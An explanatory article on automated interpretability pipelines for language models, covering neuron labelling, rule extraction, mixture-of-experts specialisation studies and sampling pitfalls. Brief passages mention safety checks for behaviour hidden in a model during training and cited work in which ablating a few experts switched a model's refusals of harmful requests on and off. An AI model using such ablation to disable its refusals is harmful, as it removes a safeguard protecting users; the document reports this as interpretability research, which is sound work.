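# Automated pipelines for labelling neurons and extracting rules from neural networks

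## What does a pipeline for labelling neurons and extracting rules do?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, which is set by training rather than by a programmer, and nobody knows beforehand what any one unit will respond to. The developers of a large language model, the type of network behind chatbots, can print out all of its billions of weights and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

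A pipeline for labelling neurons and extracting rules is a chain of automated tools that researchers use to try to describe in words how a trained network works. It takes the network as input and produces short descriptions of its parts, if-then rules that predict its behaviour, and warnings based on both. Researchers automate the work because a mid-sized language model has several hundred thousand neurons, and the largest have many millions.

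### The parts of the network

In this literature, a neuron is one hidden unit of a network layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Image classifiers often apply the same unit to every patch of an image, which yields one number per patch, and researchers usually reduce these to one number per image. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and a neuron outputs a number for each token.

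Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a shared memory that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers between them, also called feed-forward layers, work on one token at a time. The neurons that the pipeline labels are the hidden units of these MLP layers.

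In the earliest transformers an MLP neuron compared the residual stream with one set of weights and output the result, or zero if the result was negative. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried out gated versions, and model families such as Llama and OLMo now use one of them, SwiGLU. A gated neuron has three weight vectors, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, lay out: a gate vector *g*, an input vector *u* and an output vector *o*. If *x* is the residual stream after rescaling, then

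activation: *a* = Swish(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*), where Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*))

addition to the residual stream: *a* × *o*

The dot product *g* · *x* is large when the residual stream points the same way as the gate vector. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones close to zero. Suppose the gate reading is 4 and the input reading is 2. Swish(4) is about 3.93, so the activation is about 7.9. With an input reading of −2, the activation is about −7.9, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. With a gate reading of −5, the activation is close to zero for any modest input reading. Swish(−1) is about −0.27, so a weakly negative gate reading still produces a small activation, with the opposite sign to the input reading.

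As a result, such a neuron can be strongly active in a positive or a negative direction, possibly on different kinds of text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) points out that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, so only the amount varies with the context. A label can therefore describe what makes the neuron active or what it adds to the output, and the two descriptions may not match.

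Many recent models replace the single MLP in a layer with a set of smaller ones that sit side by side. This is a mixture-of-experts layer, and each small MLP is an expert. In the notation of Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, slightly simplified, a router gives each of the *N* experts a score for the current token, keeps the few with the highest scores and turns their scores into weights *r*. The layer's output is the weighted sum

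*y* = *r*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *r*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *r*_N *E*_N(*x*)

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *r*ᵢ is zero for every expert that the router passed over. The model Mixtral-8x7B runs a quarter of its experts on each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 6%. Each expert has gated neurons of its own. On a token that the router sends elsewhere, these neurons have no activation at all, which is different from an activation of zero.

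### The stages, followed through one neuron

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Expert mapping | Many texts, with the router's choices for each token | For each expert, the kinds of token it processes |
| Activation analysis | Many texts or images, run through the network | A record of each neuron's activations, with its strongest examples |
| Labelling | Examples on which a neuron is active, and others on which it is not | A short description in words, with a score |
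| Rule extraction | Yes-or-no conditions about inputs or neurons, and the network's answers | If-then rules |
| Merging | Rules from several neurons, layers or experts | One rule set |
| Safety checks | Labels or rules, and new inputs | A warning, or a list of items for a person to examine |

A network without experts enters the chain at the second stage.

Suppose a language model answers additions such as "37 + 43 =", and neuron 12 in one of its experts is active mostly when the sum ends in 0. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) describes real neurons that respond to results with a certain pattern of digits or within a certain range.

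The pipeline first maps the experts by running a large body of text through the model and recording which experts the router picks for each token. Suppose the router sends the equals sign to expert 5, which contains neuron 12, in most additions. That alone is weak evidence that the expert did much, because a selected expert can still output a vector near zero, as Herbst and colleagues caution. A useful map therefore also records how much each expert adds to the residual stream.

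The next tool stores the activation of neuron 12 at the equals sign in a large number of additions and sorts them. The additions near the top include 37 + 43, 120 + 60 and 8 + 2. Rules need yes-or-no conditions, so a threshold has to turn the stored numbers into the statement "neuron 12 is active". *ERIC* (2020), a method for image classifiers, treats this step, called quantisation, as one of the two main components of rule extraction, along with constructing the rules. The choice of threshold affects later steps, because a low one counts faint activations that may make no difference to the answer and a high one discards activations that matter.

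If the record had also shown neuron 12 active on French surnames, the neuron would be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. No single short label fits such a neuron. In late 2026, researchers reopened the dispute over how common and how serious this problem is.

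Researchers usually get around polysemantic neurons by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and rebuilds the original activations from them. Each feature is a direction across many neurons, which Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread calls "a vector over the neurons". The pipeline then labels features instead of neurons, so the labels describe an approximation of the network rather than its own units.

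For neuron 12 the labelling tool, itself a language model, reads the strongest examples and writes "sums ending in 0". A scoring model then receives the label without the activations and predicts, for 1,000 new additions, whether the neuron is active. The invented results are these:

| | Neuron active | Neuron not active |
|---|---|---|
| Label predicts active | 80 | 20 |
| Label predicts not active | 40 | 860 |

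Precision is the share of the predicted activations that really occur: 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the real activations that the label predicts: 80 out of 120, or 0.67. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.73 here and falls towards zero if either part does. Plain accuracy would flatter the label. It comes to 94%, but a label that never predicted any activity would reach 88%, simply because the neuron is silent most of the time.

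F1 can also give similar scores to labels that differ in meaning. If the 40 missed activations all fall on sums ending in 5, and the test contains 100 such sums, the label "sums divisible by 5" would catch all 120 activations with 200 predictions. Its precision would be 0.60, its recall 1 and its F1 0.75, close to the first label's F1.

Neither score shows that the model uses neuron 12 for anything. To test that, researchers use ablation. They replace a component's activation with zero or with its average value and look for changes in the model's behaviour. Zero is simpler, but it may be an unusual value for that neuron, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual value itself. If the model starts to miss sums ending in 0 after the ablation but still gets the others right, neuron 12 contributed to its answers for sums ending in 0.

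Rule extraction works with predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "neuron 12 is active" or "the first number is even". A simple rule about the invented model would be: if neuron 12 is active, the model's answer ends in 0; otherwise it does not. The main measure of such a rule set is fidelity:

fidelity = inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer / all inputs tested

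*Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) distinguishes fidelity from accuracy, which is how well the rules match the correct answers. A rule set that reproduces a network's mistakes has high fidelity but no accuracy on those inputs. If the invented model answers all 1,000 additions correctly, the rule agrees with it 940 times (80 + 860), a fidelity of 94%. That is only four percentage points higher than the fidelity of the rule "the answer never ends in 0", which is right 90% of the time because only 100 of the answers end in 0.

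El Mekkaoui and colleagues also list completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover. Completeness matters when a rule set has no "otherwise" clause, because a few narrow rules can agree with the network wherever they apply but leave most inputs without a prediction.

The merging stage combines rules from many neurons into one set. It removes duplicates and needs a way to settle conflicts, for example when neuron 12 points to an answer ending in 0 and another neuron points to one ending in 5. It can also join rules end to end. "If the sum ends in 0, neuron 12 is active" and "if neuron 12 is active, the answer ends in 0" combine into "if the sum ends in 0, the answer ends in 0". In the invented counts, the first rule holds in 80 of the 100 cases to which it applies, and the second in 80 of 120. The joined rule holds in 100 of 100, because the model adds correctly. This accuracy is not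 evidence that the answers depend on neuron 12, which no longer appears in the rule.

The last stage applies the labels and rules to new inputs. Suppose a firm totals invoices with this model and worries that it sometimes rounds to the nearest ten. A safety check could work out each true total with a calculator and raise a warning whenever neuron 12 is active but the true total does not end in 0. On the counts above, 40 of the 900 other additions would trigger a false warning, with no rounding involved. Real checks are used to detect more serious problems, such as harmful text or behaviour that someone has hidden in a model during training, but errors from the earlier stages affect them in the same way.

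### Four kinds of claim

Readers of such a pipeline's output need to know what kind of statement it makes. The weakest kind is an association, meaning that two things occur together in the data examined. In the invented test, neuron 12 is active on 80% of the sums ending in 0 and on about 4% of the rest. The neuron could be responding to something else that round sums tend to share, such as round numbers in the question.

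A label's predictions have to hold on new data. The label "sums ending in 0" meets this requirement if a scorer can use it to predict when neuron 12 will be active on additions that weren't used to write the label. The scorer can predict this correctly even if the label isn't the right explanation, as long as the new additions resemble the old ones.

Testing a causal claim about a neuron requires an intervention. For example, an ablation can support the claim "Neuron 12 helps the model with sums ending in 0". An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, since other neurons may compensate for the missing one by performing the same function.

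A proof that a rule agrees with a model holds for every input in a stated region. For example, if the wording of the question is fixed and the model's answers involve no randomness, someone could prove that a rule agrees with the model on every addition of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 by running all 10,000. The proof would not cover 100 + 100. For some small networks, the extraction method itself can guarantee agreement. The full rule list in *NN2Rules* (2022) is a complete decomposition of its network, so its fidelity is 100% and needs no test. The network may still be wrong, because the proof covers only whether the rules agree with it.

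### Where the stages come from

Researchers developed these stages in separate traditions, which tend to make different kinds of claims. Rule extraction is the oldest. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date its first method to 1988 and count many more in the 1990s, followed by a decline and a recent revival. Most of the methods suit networks with few layers, and fidelity is a standard measure of their quality. Neuron labelling and ablation belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe work in this field as decomposing a network into parts, then describing what the parts do, then validating the descriptions. Developers adopted mixture-of-experts layers to save computation, and researchers asked what each expert does only later.

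The traditions sometimes mean different things by the same word. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) presents MechaRule, which combines rule learning, group ablation and rules about single components. The paper uses "neuron" for one coordinate of the vector that an MLP layer writes to the residual stream. Many hidden units contribute to each coordinate, so it is not a neuron in the sense defined above.

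Other systems combine different stages. Herbst and colleagues go from experts to labels and scores. *GAVEL* (2026) applies rules to a language model's activations to detect misuse, but language-model agents write those rules from a description of the unwanted scenario rather than extracting them from the network. No published system appears to run all six stages.

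## What do the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise in?

Researchers who have looked inside current models mostly find a finer division of labour among experts than a split by subject, such as medicine or law. They disagree about whether a typical expert has one narrow job or several unrelated ones, partly because they have measured different things.

### Counting the router's choices

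The simplest map needs only a log of the router's choices, from which researchers compare how often it picks each expert on different topics. Many of them use the Pile, a collection of text from labelled sources such as GitHub (computer code) and PubMed (medical papers). For a given expert and source,

routing preference = share of the expert's tokens that come from the source / share of all tokens that come from the source

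If code makes up 8% of the corpus but 24% of the tokens routed to one expert, that expert's preference for code is 24/8 = 3. A value of 1 means no preference.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) calculated these ratios for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. Most ratios were close to 1, whereas if each source had its own experts, most would be near zero and a few would be very high. Individual experts did favour code or scientific papers, however. Mixtral's developers found much the same in their model in 2024.

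Researchers can also sort the log by token. Lasy and colleagues predicted the router's choices from the token's identity alone. They got an average F1 of 0.56 in one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, a small research model, but only 0.30 in a layer of gpt-oss-20b, so context must matter too.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several weaknesses of such counts. The researcher picks the categories beforehand, and a handful of sources can't show how 128 experts divide the work. A source label also covers a whole document, whereas the router chooses experts token by token, so every word of a maths problem told as a story counts as mathematics. An expert with a tiny router weight also counts as much as one that supplies most of the layer's output.

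Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token without being chosen by the router, so routing logs don't cover them. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) counted how often each expert in 13 open models contributed strongly to the answer. In the models with shared experts, the ten most frequent strong contributors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were all shared experts.

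### Probing the neurons inside an expert

Herbst and colleagues started one level down, with the neurons. They wanted to know whether neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, which have a single MLP in each layer. Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how few neurons are enough to detect a concept:

1. Choose a concept that a token either has or lacks, such as "is a verb" or "is in the numerator of a fraction". The study used 58 concepts from grammar, computer code, plain text and LaTeX, the code in which mathematicians typeset formulas.
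2. Collect 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without, and record the neurons' activations. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sent to it.
3. For each neuron, find the difference between its mean activation on tokens with the concept and its mean on tokens without it. Keep the *k* neurons with the largest differences in either direction.
4. Train a simple classifier (logistic regression) on those *k* activations, using 75% of the tokens, and calculate its F1 on the other 25%.
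5. Repeat for *k* = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, in every layer and every expert, and report the best result for each concept.

A high F1 at *k* = 1 means a single neuron detects the concept. If F1 only becomes high as *k* grows, the concept is spread over many neurons.

The team compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones. The experts did better in all four concept categories, and the gap was widest at *k* = 1, where they often came close to their best score. Mixtral did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a much smaller share of its experts on each token. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the advantage, because OLMoE beat OLMo-7B, a dense model that has about as many parameters in total and uses seven times as many on each token.

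However, the design favours models with many experts. The score for Qwen3-30B-A3B is the best of 6,144 experts (48 layers of 128). OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons to choose from, while OLMo-7B has only about 350,000. The router also shrinks the samples. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, leaving fewer than 80 for testing, and the best of several thousand scores on such small samples is partly due to luck. Routing may also raise the F1 score by itself, because if 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.95.

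The probing results are therefore good evidence that many concepts have a clean neuron somewhere in these models, but weaker evidence about the typical neuron. Herbst and colleagues do not claim that experts are free of polysemantic neurons.

### Models built to be interpretable

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, had already designed a model around the link between sparse routing and cleaner neurons. They point out that a mixture-of-experts layer is mathematically the same as a very wide MLP in which most neurons are off for any given token. To test whether width and sparsity help, they trained small dense models on records of chess games, where neurons can be compared with the known board position. For each board property, they took the F1 score of the neuron that detected it best, then averaged the scores over all properties.

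Wider layers scored higher, and layers with fewer active neurons usually did too. A model with an MLP layer 16 times as wide as its residual stream scored 0.53. A model with an MLP layer of ordinary width, four times the residual stream, scored 0.45 with a sparse autoencoder added to bring it to a similar total size. Like the best-expert probes, this measure gives a wider layer more chances of a good match.

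Their mixture-of-experts model, MoE-X, makes two changes to the standard design. Its neurons output exactly zero whenever their input reading is negative, which leaves fewer of them active. Its router also prefers the experts that will have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number from the mean and spread of each expert's weights:

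expected active neurons ≈ *D* × Φ(*μ* / *σ*)

Here *D* is the number of neurons in the expert, *μ* and *σ* are the estimated mean and standard deviation of their input readings for the current token, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(*μ* / *σ*) is the probability that a reading is positive. The formula assumes that the weights behave like random draws from a normal distribution, which training doesn't guarantee.

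Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2, an older dense model, and is more interpretable than sparse-autoencoder features. Lasy and colleagues object that the approach needs more experts than is efficient for the computing power it uses. If they are right, developers would have to give up some performance to use it.

### Labelling whole experts

If the router sends each expert a coherent set of tokens, one label might describe the whole expert. Herbst and colleagues tried labelling every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, over a thousand experts in total. They searched 2 million tokens for the passages in which each expert wrote most strongly to the residual stream, measured as the router weight times the length of the expert's output vector. A language model read 20 of these passages, along with the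 words that the expert's output made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label.

A scoring model then used the label to judge 20 other passages, ten from the same expert's strongest and ten from other experts in the layer. Most labels got an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. A label that fitted every passage would score 0.67 on this balanced test, so the useful range is only from 0.67 to 1.

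The labels describe narrow tasks. Expert 17 in the last layer of OLMoE "closes LaTeX mathematical environments by predicting closing braces and formatting markers", and its label scored a perfect 1. Another OLMoE expert completes the jargon of role-playing games, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

Some labels were too narrow. For one OLMoE expert, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", and the label described it as completing common abbreviations. The expert also completed file paths, web addresses and ordinary words such as "jungle", so the label matched only 30% of the expert's own test passages.

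To check the labels without a language model, the team sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, from 10 broad clusters to 5,000 fine ones. They then compared each expert's distribution over the clusters, *P*, with the average for its layer, *Q*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

specialisation = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*) / 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The score is 0 if the expert matches the layer's average and 1 if the two share no clusters.

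The team calculated the divergence separately for the tokens that enter an expert and the tokens that its output promotes. For the LaTeX expert, the input score rose only from 0.012 with 10 clusters to 0.065 with 5,000, while the output score rose from 0.049 to 0.349. Herbst and colleagues interpret the steep rise in output scores across the late layers as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. Part of any such rise is automatic, because splitting categories into smaller ones can never lower the divergence. The gap between the input and output scores at the same number of clusters is more informative, because it shows that this expert receives many kinds of tokens but promotes only a few.

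The team also tested the labels on new prompts. For each of 30 randomly chosen OLMoE experts, a language model used only the label to write 20 short texts, each containing a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. The team then ranked all experts in the layer by their direct contribution to the target word's score.

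In most cases the labelled expert came first or among the first eight. OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so a place in the first eight means little more than that the router picked the expert and that the expert didn't push against the target. On prompts for other experts, the router left out the labelled expert 80% of the time. This is weak evidence of selectivity, because a router that chose at random would leave it out 87.5% of the time on any one token. The router's consistent choice of the expert on the prompts written for it is more persuasive.

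### One job or several?

Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert has more than one specialism. A layer has between 8 and 128 experts in typical models, and text contains far more topics and constructions than that, so each expert has to handle several. *RouterInterp* argues that those sharing an expert are usually unrelated, for two reasons. First, unrelated subjects seldom occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, developers penalise uneven use of experts during training. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts.

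Their method explains the router's choices through the features of a sparse autoencoder, in this case one that rewrites the residual stream before the layer. It begins by calculating how close each expert is to selection:

margin = the expert's router score − the score it has to beat to be selected

effect of a feature = the feature's activation × the change in the margin per unit of that feature

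This estimates the effect of ablating the feature without performing the ablation. The method looks for features that support an expert mainly on tokens where the router picks it, and keeps up to 45 per expert. For each feature, it collects passages where the feature is active and the router picked the expert, and others where the feature is active but the router did not pick it. A language model reads both groups and writes one description, which may cover several unrelated conditions. The description of one expert in gpt-oss-20b lists bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

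To measure how mixed the experts are, the team grouped the features' labels by meaning into about 50 clusters and looked at the 20 features that best predicted each expert. These 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random sorting. The experts are clearly too mixed to fit a single cluster each, but that is a strict test, since an expert devoted to programming could easily span several clusters.

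In the main test, a scoring model used each expert's description to predict whether the router had picked that expert in new passages. The router had picked the expert in 15% of these passages. The table gives the mean F1.

| Source of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| *RouterInterp* descriptions | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Labels by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
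| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always predicting selection | 0.26 | 0.26 |

*RouterInterp* did best in every layer tested. But on gpt-oss-20b, when one of its two versions predicted that the router had picked an expert, it was right only 47% of the time. The narrower labels did badly on OLMoE because 19% of them scored zero.

The drop from above 0.8 to between 0.3 and 0.4 has several causes. Lasy and colleagues used a smaller share of positive examples (15% instead of 50%), a stricter scorer, and passages that were not limited to those where the expert responded most strongly. They also tested whether the labels predict when the router selects an expert at all, although Herbst's team had written them to describe the tokens on which the expert's output is large.

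Zhuo and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, but on what comes out of the layer, and they found much more orderly experts. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, and the first step of a sparse autoencoder is linear. The activation of any active feature therefore splits exactly into one part per expert plus a constant:

feature activation = *r*₁(*w* · *E*₁(*x*)) + *r*₂(*w* · *E*₂(*x*)) + … + constant

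where *w* is the feature's own weight vector and *r* and *E* are, as before, the router weights and expert outputs. The team kept the positive parts, averaged each expert's share over a corpus of 1.5 billion tokens and counted an expert as dominant for a feature if its share was at least 20%.

In the three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B studied, between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert. A language model labelled samples of each expert's features in layer 30 and assigned 28 of the 128 experts to computing, 21 to the form of the text (such as punctuation and document structure) and 20 to mathematics and reasoning. One computing expert handled Java and another handled the code of web pages. Of the Java expert's sampled features, 86.7% concerned Java, compared with 1.9% of features from the other experts.

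The team reports such percentages for only four experts, and the lowest is 59.1%, for arithmetic and polynomials. Some experts are mixed here too, such as number 72, which combines algorithms with exercise and fitness.

### Neurons within and across experts

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tried to reconcile the two camps by going back to neurons. They scored each neuron in six models by the total size of its contributions on a given kind of text, such as medicine, code or Chinese. In the notation used earlier,

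importance = √(sum over tokens of (*r* × *a*)²) × length of *o*

where *r* is the router weight of the neuron's expert, *a* the neuron's activation and *o* its output vector. They then compared the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for different texts. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top neurons, and samples from different domains shared 15–24%.

Some of this overlap reflects the router, since a neuron can only score when its expert runs. But the overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than expected by chance given the number of top neurons in each expert, so the samples also shared particular neurons within the experts. The format of the text mattered too, since multiple-choice questions and free-form tasks on the same subject shared only about 35% of their top neurons. A "medical" neuron may therefore be partly specific to medical exam questions.

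For each domain, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons that served only that domain, but these experts also held neurons for other domains. The router tended to favour the experts in which a domain was over-represented, with a median rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.67 across the models. After the team corrected for how often each expert ran, the correlation fell to 0.16–0.38. This suggests that the router can favour certain experts for a domain even though no expert serves that domain alone.

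| Study | What it measured | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Herbst and colleagues | Passages in which an expert's output is strongest | One narrow task per expert |
| Lasy and colleagues | Features that lead the router to pick an expert | Several unrelated specialisms per expert |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Output features that an expert mainly supplies | Mostly one subfield per expert |
| Zhou and colleagues | Neurons that contribute most in each domain | Domain neurons inside mixed experts |

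These findings conflict less than they seem to. An expert can receive many kinds of token and still write strongly on only one of them, as the LaTeX expert does, so it would look mixed in a study of its inputs and narrow in a study of its strongest outputs. The models also differ. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and gpt-oss-20b has only 32, so each expert in gpt-oss-20b has to cover more. The real disagreement is over passages where an expert's output is modest, which Herbst's labels leave out and the *RouterInterp* descriptions treat as part of the expert's role.

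### Removing an expert

None of these maps shows how the model would behave without a given expert. Developers who want to shrink a model often assume that routing statistics predict this, so they delete the experts with the lowest usage or the weakest activations. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested that assumption directly in *From Observation to Intervention*, an ICML workshop paper.

They tested four statistics on OLMoE and two other models: how often the router picks an expert, its average router weight when picked, the size of its activations and how much they vary. For each statistic, they sampled 200 token positions in five layers of each model. At each position, they replaced the output of the active expert that ranked highest on that statistic with zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked active expert.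 If the statistic is a good guide, removing the higher-ranked expert should worsen the prediction more.

None of the 60 combinations of statistic and layer passed the test. Cohen's *d*, here the mean difference in damage divided by its standard deviation, was below 0.23 in every combination. If the differences were normally distributed, a *d* of 0.23 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at about 59% of positions.

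As a control, the team ranked the experts by their router weight on the token in question instead of by an average over the corpus. This ranking predicted the damage only in the last layer of OLMoE (*d* = 0.231). Engmann and colleagues argue that the control rules out a lack of statistical power. It shows that the test could detect an effect of that size, but the test could have missed smaller ones, since each estimate has a margin of error of about 0.14. One statistic in the last layer of a Qwen model had an effect nearly as large as the control's and fell short of the team's standard only because a second significance test gave weaker support.

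The most likely reason for the null result is redundancy. In layers where almost any expert can be removed with little effect, almost any method of choosing one will look successful. In the first ten layers of OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts at a position raised the average loss by less than 0.083, which corresponds to a fall of about 8% in the probability of the correct token. In the last layer, the same removal raised the loss by 0.431, which corresponds to a fall of about 35%.

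This may not hold for heavier cuts. Zhou and colleagues removed half of all the neurons in the routed experts of two models, which were versions of models that Engmann's team had audited. Average test scores were 6 to 11 points higher when they chose the neurons by their own importance score than when they used another published criterion. The two criteria used different calibration texts, which may explain part of the gap.

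The audit tested only how much an expert is used, so an expert's label could still predict which inputs the model handles worse without that expert. There is some evidence of this. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), removing one expert lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This was among the largest effects in the study, and the model's layers had several hundred experts each, so the result may not generalise to ordinary models. Lasy and colleagues also cite work in which ablating a small set of experts switched a model's refusals of harmful requests on and off. They note that such results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but don't rule out that it does other things too.

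### What a map of experts establishes

A routing log establishes associations, and only for the corpus behind it. A different mix of text could change an expert's apparent speciality.

What a label predicts about an expert depends on how researchers wrote and tested it. The labels of Herbst and colleagues work well for identifying when an expert responds most strongly. The *RouterInterp* descriptions are better for predicting when an expert will be selected in general, though they are still often wrong.

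There is little causal evidence for the experts' labels. Measuring an expert's direct contribution to a word shows what it added on that run of the model, but the other experts might have compensated if it had been removed. A causal test of a label would remove the expert, both on inputs that fit the label and on inputs that don't, and compare the damage with that from removing other active experts. None of the four mapping studies in the table reports such a test for its labels.

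No one has proved that an expert's label holds for every input in a stated region. Zhuo and colleagues' formula for dividing a feature among experts is exact on every token where the feature is active, but it guarantees only that the arithmetic is correct. Whether "Java" is the right name for what the expert supplies is still a matter of prediction.

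## Is the single neuron the right unit to analyse?

An expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, so even a good label for it leaves out most of the detail. Pipelines that need finer descriptions label single neurons or the features of a sparse autoencoder. From 2023 most researchers preferred features, because the neurons they examined seemed to have no clear meaning. In late 2026 several teams argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than earlier work had suggested. Part of the disagreement comes from how each side records and samples activations.

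### Choosing the text and the examples

To analyse activations, a tool first runs a corpus through the model and records each neuron's output at each token. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that several of these studies use, has 458,752 neurons. Their activations on just 2 million tokens would be nearly a trillion numbers, so tools keep only a small sample for each neuron, along with the surrounding text.

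The size of the corpus limits how many examples of a feature the sample can contain. On Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the insides of language models, the page for one sparse-autoencoder feature of Qwen3-32B draws on 16,384 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, or about 2.1 million tokens. The feature is active on 0.004% of them, or about 84 tokens. A feature ten times rarer would be active on about eight, and one that responds to something absent from the Pile would be active on none.

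The next choice is which activations to keep. Suppose a tool keeps the 20 strongest activations of the invented neuron 12, and all of them fall on sums ending in 0. In the earlier test, 40 of the neuron's 120 activations fell on other sums, so a random sample of 30 would include about ten such activations. A labeller shown the random sample might conclude that the neuron has no clear meaning. Both samples are accurate, but the strongest activations show what the neuron responds to most, while the random sample shows what a typical activation looks like.

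Negative activations complicate this further. When the gate reading is strongly positive, Swish(*z*) is almost equal to *z*, so a gated neuron's activation is roughly the product of its gate and input readings:

(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*) = ¼ [((*g* + *u*) · *x*)² − ((*g* − *u*) · *x*)²]

With a gate reading of 4 and an input reading of 2, this gives ¼ (6² − 2²) = 8, close to the exact value of 7.9. The activation is strongly positive only when the residual stream points along *g* + *u*, and strongly negative only when it points along *g* − *u*. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, note that these two directions are nearly at right angles. A neuron's two extremes may therefore have nothing in common, and a tool that lists examples of both together can make the neuron look polysemantic even if each extreme has a single meaning. Shabalin and Piotrowski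 treat the extremes as separate units, which Cammarata calls the neuron's poles.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how much the sampling range matters. They compared neurons in one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. They tested how easily a judge could tell one unit's examples from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably further when the examples came from the whole range. A neuron's weaker activations often formed several coherent groups.

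### How the corpus changes a label

The best-known warning about corpora comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, who studied an early Google language model. They use "neuron" for one of the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a whole sentence, so these are not hidden units of an MLP layer. For each neuron they looked at the ten sentences with the highest values in each of four corpora. Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each of these three:

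| Corpus | Examples among the strongest sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Question-answering passages from Wikipedia | Historical events, with the date at the start |
| Novels | Someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie |

A researcher with only the Quora questions would have labelled the neuron "song titles" and found plenty of support for it.

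To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the team had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences, but also in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 coordinates. Across the four corpora, the team counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

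Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's sentence vectors. Each corpus occupies its own region of the space, and a simple classifier could tell the corpora apart with high accuracy. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction within one corpus are therefore likely to be near each other and have something in common, even if the direction itself has no meaning.

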